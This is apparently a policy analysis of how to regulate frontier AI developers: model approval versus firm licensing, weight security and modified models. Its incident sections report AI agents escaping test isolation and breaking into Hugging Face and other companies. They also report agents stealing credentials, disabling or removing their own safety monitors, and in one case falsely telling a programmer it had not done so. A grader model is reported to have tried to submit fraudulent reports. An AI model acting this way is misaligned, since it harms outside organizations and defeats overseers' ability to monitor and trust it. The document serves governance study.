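The Commission did not name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. She had also called a meeting of the 60-expert scientific panel that advises the AI Office on October 9. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients also included Chinese firms and that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies by October 11.

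Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the EU's requests for information as a step that may come before a formal investigation. Some outlets less precisely call them an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Coverage up to mid-October 2026 mentions no fine and no order restricting a model.

That is not surprising after ten weeks, and it is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces political pressure against strict enforcement. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened serious consequences. A decision to withdraw a leading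 American model would bring a much stronger reaction.

The requests could also bring the dispute over unreleased models to court. Article 91 lets the Commission ask only for information it needs to check compliance with the act's duties for general-purpose models. A company could refuse to answer questions about a model it never released, arguing that those duties do not cover unreleased models. If the Commission fined the company for refusing, judges would have to decide whether the act covered the model.

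## Whether the risk lies in the model or the organization

Supporters of the two designs disagree mainly about whether the danger lies in the model or in the organization that develops it, and the incidents of 2026 help to test this. If the model matters most, two models from one company should behave very differently in the same setting, whereas if the organization matters most, one model should be much safer in a careful setting than in a careless one. There is evidence for both predictions, but for most of the incidents, a check at release would have come too late or would never have taken place.

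### How a model can cause harm inside a company

A developer's staff often use a model under different conditions than its customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* groups the differences under configuration, access and the stakes of the work. Customers of developer A can use model M only with its safeguards on, and they can't reach A's servers. In March, three months before release, an engineer at A might run M without those safeguards and let it edit the company's code or start training runs.

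Some of this work shapes later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls such jobs "privileged tasks." They include doing AI research, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining training systems. OpenAI, for example, uses models to grade other models' work, and during reinforcement learning a poor grader can reinforce bad behavior in the model being trained.

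In June an internal OpenAI model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The model's grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. On October 6 a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

Automated research could also move faster than a regulator can revise its standards. ARI would therefore require developers to report confidentially each quarter on the automation of their research, and to report major changes within four business days.

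A model can also do damage as an agent, a program that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task in many steps. Agents inside a company may be able to change the systems meant to monitor them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work. On October 3 a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not.

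The remaining danger is that a company may have a capability nobody outside knows about. Customers, rivals and independent researchers probe a model after its release, but they cannot probe one that stays inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organization Apollo Research, argued that researchers understand internally deployed systems least, and acknowledged that it could find little information about their use. Insiders might misuse such a model, or use it to concentrate power, and nobody outside would be able to object. This remains hypothetical, since none of the incidents described below involved an insider doing so, but they do provide evidence of agents causing harm in and through company systems.

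### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July breach to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it still let them install software through an internal server called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got the server to contact the internet on its behalf.

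An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on July 5 did not realize how significant these discoveries were. Staff rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. They restarted their cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

The main evaluation, ExploitGym, gave agents pieces of software to break into. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. On July 10 one found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and the next day agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 taking part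 in the attack.

Agents also attacked OpenAI and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alert on July 19 finally led staff to investigate, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

A release check would not have covered the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. The government's June limits on GPT-5.6 governed which customers could use the model but did not cover how OpenAI tested it.

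OpenAI's own findings support overseeing the organization. It had software that monitored agents' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work), but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when it added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI made both estimates afterwards, when it knew what to look for, but they suggest that how it ran the models made a large difference.

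There is less independent evidence about the weeks when OpenAI missed the warning signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. For May and June, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account.

### Which incidents each design would have covered

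After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Claude should have had no internet access in any of them. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that an error gave it access in some, and that it attacked real organizations as though they were part of the test. It stole credentials and a database from one organization and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the three breaches involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

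Three breaches in 141,006 evaluations is about one in 47,000. Claude could attack a real organization only when the isolation failed, so this rate doesn't measure how often it would do so with internet access. The audit also missed a case. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had relied on AI to search the records, and in August found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. That incident dated from January and involved Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month.

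Irregular, a contractor testing a Meta model, accidentally gave it internet access, and the model broke into another company and changed its internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in an incident that also began with a misconfigured test. A firm license that applied only to the developer's own staff might not cover a mistake like Irregular's, but a license could also make the developer responsible for anyone it hires to test a model.

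An October case shows how a model can cause trouble after release. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told about 40 agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant benchmark, for administrator credentials. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found and reconnected to the real server. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm that. These details come from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, so they should be read with some caution.

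The table sorts the main incidents by what each design would have covered. "Release check" means a model approval required only before release.

| Incident in 2026 | Had the developer released the model? | What failed | Release check | Continuing duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models attack real organizations during tests, from January | No for Opus 4.6 and the internal model; unclear for the others | Anthropic left some tests connected to the internet | Too late for Opus 4.6; never for the internal model | Apply |
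| OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government website, June | No | The model bypassed access controls, and the grader did not consistently penalize it | Does not apply | Apply |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | No for the main model; yes for GPT-5.6 Sol | Isolation, monitoring and response to warnings | Applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol | Apply |
| Meta and Google models enter other companies' systems, disclosed August and September | Unclear | Test environments had internet access by mistake | Depends on the model's status | Apply, if they extend to contractors |
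| OpenAI research model reaches an outside chatbot, September 20 | No | Isolation, and a slow decision to stop | Does not apply | Apply |
| GPT-6 Astra agent removes its monitor, October 6 | Yes | The agent was able to remove its own monitoring | Applies to the model, but not to OpenAI's internal tools | Apply |
| Trajectory Labs' agents probe Epoch AI's website, October 20 | Yes, with restricted access | Instructions never to stop, and agents that evaded blocks | Applies | Apply to Google, but not to Trajectory Labs |

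California also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has not named the website its model took the hospital data from, so the two may be the same incident.

The last column is partly true by definition, since duties on a developer can cover almost anything the developer does. It doesn't show that a firm license would have prevented these incidents. OpenAI had already tested the environment its agents escaped from, and they got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, so an inspector might well have approved the environment too. An inspector would have been more likely to notice that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations, because that only required comparing the monitoring system with the list of tests.

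A government could close much of the gap in the release column by requiring approval before a company uses a model internally. For M, that would mean approval by March. But a regulator needs test results before it can approve a model, and several of the worst incidents happened during tests. The government would therefore also need to regulate how companies conduct tests, which means regulating the organization.

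### Evidence that the model matters

The best evidence on the other side comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. Both the attacks and the targets were simulated.

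OpenAI made both models, yet Astra attacked more than four times as often as the other. AISI ran the tests, so OpenAI's monitoring and incident response are unlikely to explain the difference. An inspector who read only OpenAI's procedures would have missed it.

The fourfold difference between the models is much smaller than the 100-fold effect OpenAI found from changing the instructions and surrounding software. The two figures come from different tests, and the larger one is OpenAI's own, so they can't show which factor matters more in general. But they suggest that a model might pass a review in the form customers receive and still be dangerous in the form staff use.

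OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also supports judging each model separately. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The company kept GPT-6 Astra in service. It voluntarily did what an approval regulator would do, but canceling a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

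A company's safeguards can also depend on how its models behave. OpenAI presented monitoring as one of its main remedies for the Hugging Face breach, and within six weeks two of its agents had switched off or removed monitoring tools. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that reasonable monitoring would have caught the July breach but objects that monitoring treats only the symptoms. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies need to fix how they train models and do not yet know how to do it.

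OpenAI partly agrees. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Its investigators found that attempts to probe infrastructure and send unauthorized messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training had rewarded some of the probing.

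This makes the distinction between model and organization less clear. By July the model tended to cheat, partly because of what OpenAI had rewarded in training. Testing the model can reveal such a tendency, and overseeing the company can reveal that its training is making it worse.

Safety training may have side effects. On November 18 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A regulator who checked only whether OpenAI had done this training would have counted it as a safeguard.

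One test may not detect a dangerous tendency. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents wrote that breaking into the company was unethical and took no part, while others noted that it was probably unauthorized and carried on. A reviewer who ran the model a few times, one agent at a time, could have seen only agents that refused. The reviewer would also have missed how agents influenced each other on the message board, where one with doubts went ahead after another told it to.

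### Training pauses and who controlled them

Companies also stopped work on their models several times in 2026, mostly on terms they set themselves. In July OpenAI paused internal use of one model while it built new safeguards, which Mowshowitz praised in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

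A regulator that approves model releases would have had no role in most of these decisions, because the companies were pausing research rather than withdrawing products. A licensing authority could require a company to pause after certain events and to show what it had fixed before resuming. This power would have mattered in September, when OpenAI's new safeguards failed less than a month after the company announced them.

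On September 20 an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had said in August that staff handling its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category and California is right about the delay, OpenAI missed its deadline by well over an hour. An examiner could use the company's records to check the alert's category and the length of the delay.

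Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI.

### Who was responsible

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the organization. When he sued OpenAI on November 16, he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

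California needs a defendant who is at fault, while OpenAI benefits if the problem is industry-wide. Similar incidents did happen at other companies, as OpenAI says, but Anthropic, Google and Meta traced theirs to tests that accidentally had internet access, an ordinary management failure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security professionals would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy," and that a conventional cybersecurity firm could face lawsuits for similar mistakes.

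The suit is about OpenAI's conduct and does not depend on whether the company released the models. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count them differently. More importantly, the state wants an order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. That order would resemble the conditions of a firm license, but it would come after the harm and apply to only one company.

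### The limits of the public record

Most of the evidence comes from the companies and covers a small, uneven share of what happened. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be minor.

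The companies also learned of many incidents late. Forlini found that most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October had happened in May or June, and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. Outsiders found some of them first. Independent investigators identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to leave messages, according to ITPro. OpenAI said it had thought another incident, which involved a wiki, was similar to ones it had already shared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that the field has no clear standard for such reports.

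These gaps make it risky to compare companies by number of incidents. Anthropic found its first three breaches because it went looking for them, and a company that reports none may not have looked. The published cases also give little idea of how often models misbehave. OpenAI made the same point about its own reports, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

A better answer would require reports of minor incidents and near misses as well as serious incidents, with enough detail to compare the same model in different settings. Few governments are ready to collect such reports. Of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

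## Security of model weights, research secrets and staff

In most of the incidents of 2026, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. Security also has to stop outsiders from breaking in and staff from taking secrets out. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that rules about how a developer handles its models would do nothing about algorithm theft or sabotage by staff. They are largely right, but the weights are part of the model, and a regulator could refuse to approve a model until its developer stores them securely.

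### What a thief could take

Developer A has several things to protect:

- **The weights of M.** From June anyone can use M through A's website, but the weights stay secret. A thief with a copy could run M without A's safeguards or monitoring.
- **Checkpoints and unreleased models.** These include versions of M from before its safety training, and models that A gave up on.
- **Training methods.** A may know how to get more out of the same chips and data than its rivals do.
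- **Evaluation results.** These would tell an attacker what M can do with its safeguards off, and which ways around them worked.
- **Systems and people with access.** An attacker who controls an engineer's account, or the engineer, may be able to reach everything else.

Stealing weights is attractive because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of the computing needed to run a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

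A stolen training method is less useful at first, because the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The paper cites research estimating that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is close to Mertens and colleagues' figure.

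### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a five-level security scale that companies and researchers now use widely. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It defines each level by the attacks that a system should be able to stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Some of the measures it adds |
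|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider | Software that makes weights hard to copy, sweeps for hidden devices, an insider-threat program |
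| SL4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | An isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone |

Frontier models' weights take up terabytes, so limiting the rate of outgoing data can greatly slow a thief. If A's hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the system that stores M, copying one terabyte would take almost 12 days.

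But an attacker has many other options. RAND listed 38, including unpatched software, bribery, extortion, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, so guarding a server well achieves little if a researcher keeps a second copy of the weights on a laptop.

The measures in the table apply to a company's networks, buildings and staff, which usually serve all of its models, and not to M itself. Two companies could hold identical weights, one at SL1 and the other at SL4. This is the best argument for making security a duty of the firm.

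The highest levels of the scale would be difficult to write into law. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance and said they were not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Beyond those levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

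RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Researchers have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it. Requiring SL5 now would amount to a ban, but a regulator could require SL2 in a license or an approval with some confidence today, and SL3 with a little more justification.

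### How secure developers claim to be

Companies have published security targets, but the targets reveal little about how well the companies meet them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help with a chemical or biological attack, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its security to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. This goal falls somewhat short of SL3, which covers attacks by insiders.

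Outsiders have only fragments of evidence about developers' actual security practices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggested in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the basic measures, but they did not audit any. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND's measures prohibit from SL2 upward. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters without a human attacker directing them. This is a poor sign for defenses that should also stop a determined insider, although it does not show that the agents could have copied any weights.

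Customers and journalists can't do much to check a company's security, because publishing more detail about it would help attackers. Someone with legal authority has to inspect the company from the inside, whether the government licenses firms or approves models.

### What the laws and proposals require

The rules differ most in what they protect and whether anyone sets a minimum standard.

| Rule | What the developer must protect | Standard | When it must report stolen weights |
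|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | "Adequate" protection; companies that sign the Code set a goal and name the attackers they mean to stop | Within five days, under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | None; a large developer describes its own practices | Within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury |
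| FRONTIER Act | Nonpublic weights of frontier models | A large developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's proposal | The whole development environment | Protection scaled to the consequences of a breach | Within 15 days |

The EU Code of Practice is the most detailed of these on model weights. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers, and they commit to background checks on staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights. The protection lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The Code sensibly exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download.

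SB 53 is much weaker, since it sets no minimum standard for security or anything else in a developer's framework. Its reporting rule is also badly designed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, even though a warning would be most useful then.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, makes unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights reportable in itself. It also directs the new Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for each part of a safety framework, including cybersecurity. That official could require a security level like SL3, which no California official can do under SB 53.

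However, the bill's cybersecurity item covers only the weights of models above 10^26 operations. It does not mention training methods, evaluation results or smaller models. M took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the item also excludes checkpoints saved during the first 10^26 operations. Those checkpoints are M's least capable, so this gap is minor, but the omission of training methods is more serious.

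Anthropic is the only one of the four to name algorithmic secrets. Developers would have to test their defenses regularly by simulating attacks, including insider attacks, on weights, algorithmic secrets and training systems. They would tell the government what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. But Anthropic specifies no required level of security, and its list of civil penalties covers missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, not poor security. An agency might therefore be unable to fine a developer for poor security unless the developer lied about it.

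A separate RAND report studied how regulators enforce security rules in high-risk sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements that a working system needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 provides for enforcement but sets no real security requirement. Anthropic's proposal has a broad security requirement and some verification, but little enforcement.

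### Secure storage as a condition of approval

A regulator could refuse to approve M unless A keeps the weights at SL3, lists every place that holds a copy, vets everyone with access to the weights and lets inspectors check. Similarly, in an emergency, the Secretary's order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict a model unless the developer has particular security measures in place.

This condition would improve more than M's storage, because A could not secure M without also securing the network, buildings and login system that M shares with the rest of the company. A would have a strong reason to hurry, since it earns nothing from M until it complies. A licensed company with weak security would probably go on earning while it argued with the regulator. So an approval can include security duties for weights, and may enforce them better than a license would.

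If A needs approval only for the June release, the condition takes effect after A has already held M in training, in research and in internal use, three of the five settings in which RAND thinks weights need protection. A checkpoint from the last week of training is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and A could lose it months before the regulator starts its review. Requiring approval before training would solve this, but the regulator would have to review every large training run.

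Model approval covers abandoned models less easily. Suppose company A trains a second model, N, and drops it because it helps too readily with designing pathogens. N may be the most dangerous file A owns, but no release conditions cover it because A never seeks approval to release it. An approval for training could cover N, but only if its conditions lasted until A deleted every copy. Otherwise, A could argue that the approval ended with the project.

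The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but its emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. So if N sat untouched on a badly protected server, the Secretary would struggle to find an activity to suspend. The EU Code's promise of protection until deletion handles N better, provided that the EU act applies to a model its developer never released.

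Staff who change projects create another gap. If M's approval required A to vet and monitor people with access to M, the monitoring could stop when an engineer moved to an unrelated project, although she would still know how M works and might still have a password that nobody had cancelled. The administrators who run A's network may never have worked on M, but they can often access more than its engineers can. A regulator could add conditions to M's approval to cover all of these people, but it would then be regulating A's workforce, and a firm license would be a simpler way to do that.

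### Secrets that have no weights

A training method can exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of employees, so there may be no single file that a regulator could order A to lock up. A few sentences at a party may reveal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such knowledge and asked 20 experts about the threat. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

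The main defense is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. At the second of the study's five levels, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal labels, restricted access and software that monitors staff for unusual behavior. A company also has to compartmentalize its AI tools, because a coding assistant with access to all the company's code could reveal one team's methods to another.

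Approving M can't do much of this. After the regulator approves M, A might discover a method, use it only in small experiments, and lose it before any large model contains it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legislature could hardly list the dangerous algorithms in advance, and that a good list might give secrets away. A license avoids this problem by regulating how A decides what is sensitive and who may see it, so the law doesn't have to name any algorithm.

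Security is the strongest part of the case for licensing, but a security duty could easily go too far. At the study's fourth security level, employees would have to report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth, the company might need on-site living quarters, and nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. These measures might suit a few secrets of military importance, but they would make ordinary research very slow.

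Secrecy also harms safety in some ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a company should protect, because spreading some of them is useful. If one company finds a better way to stop models from deceiving their users, the public benefits when its rivals learn it. Compartmentalizing information also leaves fewer employees able to notice problems and limits what a whistleblower can report. The study includes whistleblower protection from its second level upward, and a license that requires secrecy should include it too.

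A reasonable starting point would be to require the second level for all research at frontier developers and the third for methods that would greatly speed up a rival or make a weapon easier to build. The regulator would still have to judge whether A has put its methods in the right category, and few officials could do that today.

### What a firm license would miss

A license binds A, but other organizations may hold M. If A rents its computers, a cloud provider stores the weights, and the provider's guards and administrators protect them. The fifth setting in RAND's report is a copy that a separate organization, such as a bank or a defense ministry, runs on its own machines. A could therefore have excellent security while a customer protected its copy of M only to SL1.

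An approval has an advantage here because its conditions can apply wherever the model runs. The regulator could allow M to run only in places that meet SL3, whoever owns them. A licensing authority could get a similar result by making A responsible for its suppliers and customers, and RAND's SL3 measures already call for suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. But this would depend on A's contracts, and a small developer may not be able to demand an inspection from one of the world's largest cloud companies. The government might therefore need to regulate the hosts directly.

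Contractors and evaluators raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Both designs would send more outsiders into A's systems to test models or inspect records, and a spy could bribe any of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, A could restrict what auditors copy and make them work on its premises. Anthropic would go further and require evaluators, and any other third party with early or privileged access, to maintain security in proportion to what they could misuse.

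Neither licensing firms nor approving models does much about staff who have left. A license can require a firm to close a departing engineer's accounts and remind her of her obligations, but she will still know the firm's training methods. If she joins a laboratory abroad, the government has to rely on trade-secret law, which works slowly and mostly after the damage is done.

Losing a license could even make security worse. If a regulator closed A for repeated breaches, A would still have the weights of M and N but would soon have no revenue to pay the people guarding them, and some of those people would be looking for new jobs. A licensing statute would need to specify who takes custody of a closed company's models, who pays for their protection, and when the custodian must delete them.

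## Updated, fine-tuned, distilled and open-weight versions of an approved model

If a regulator approves M in June, its evidence concerns the June version. Developer A might then update M in August and distil a smaller model from it in October, and a customer might fine-tune M in November. Several versions would be in use by December, even if A guarded M's weights perfectly. An approval scheme therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one.

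Any rule about which changes need a new review will sometimes be wrong. If every change needs one, A must wait for permission to fix a hole in its safeguards. If only large changes need one, somebody can strip out M's safeguards with a small change, and the approval will still cover a model the regulator never tested. Legislators have often measured the size of a change by its training compute, because a company can estimate that before it starts. But compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a change makes a model.

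### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider," the act's term for the company responsible for a model on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the effect as significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

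The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore catch modest changes to large models while missing drastic changes to small ones. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

One third of M's 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 10^26. The customer's 10^23 is a thousandth of that, so the customer would not become a provider.

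If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, such as M, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The customer is still well below this. But a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify M would be a provider only if it could not know or estimate M's compute. A could prevent this problem by telling its customers how much compute it used to train M.

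The fallback is stricter for small models. Suppose somebody uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune A's small October model, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is far below one third of the original training compute. But if A has not disclosed that compute and nobody outside A can estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, and the modifier becomes a provider. The same amount of fine-tuning would bring no duties if it were done on M, which is much more capable.

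A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. This suggests that A should foresee smaller changes, including attempts to remove M's safeguards, and address them in its own risk assessment.

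The guidelines treat A's own updates as part of the lifecycle that began with M's pretraining, so the August update does not create a new model, however large it is. This definition works in the EU act because A must keep assessing M's risks throughout that lifecycle. In an approval scheme without such a duty, it would let the June approval cover everything A did to M afterwards.

A has not published M's weights, so the customer has to fine-tune M through A's service. The Commission says that control of the weights may also be important in deciding who made a modification, so A might count as the modifier and remain responsible for the customer's version. This is sensible, since A can inspect the customer's training data and refuse to run the job.

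The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The act also has a separate test for high-risk AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its provider. So a customer could take on duties for a system built on M while remaining far below the one-third line for M itself.

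### A change in how the model is deployed

The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. It sets no compute threshold for such changes. The developer would have to publish a new report on a substantial modification but would not need permission to make it.

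This definition works well in the case of the November customer. A would have to report when it first offered fine-tuning, before any customer used it, and the regulator would not need to examine each customer's version. The definition would also require A to report a decision to publish M's weights, even if A had not changed them.

It deals less well with the August update. Suppose further training makes M much better at hacking, but A offers it to the same customers through the same website. A could argue that no report is due because it hasn't changed how it deploys the model. The government could reply that better hacking is a new feature, or that the updated M is a "new" model, a term the bill doesn't define. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and should make clear that a large gain in a dangerous capability qualifies as one.

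California law does not define the "substantially modified version" of a model that needs a new report. Instead, a large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. Developer A would therefore write its own test for whether the August update needs a new report, and could write a lenient one.

### Could the customer become a frontier developer?

California's 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative.

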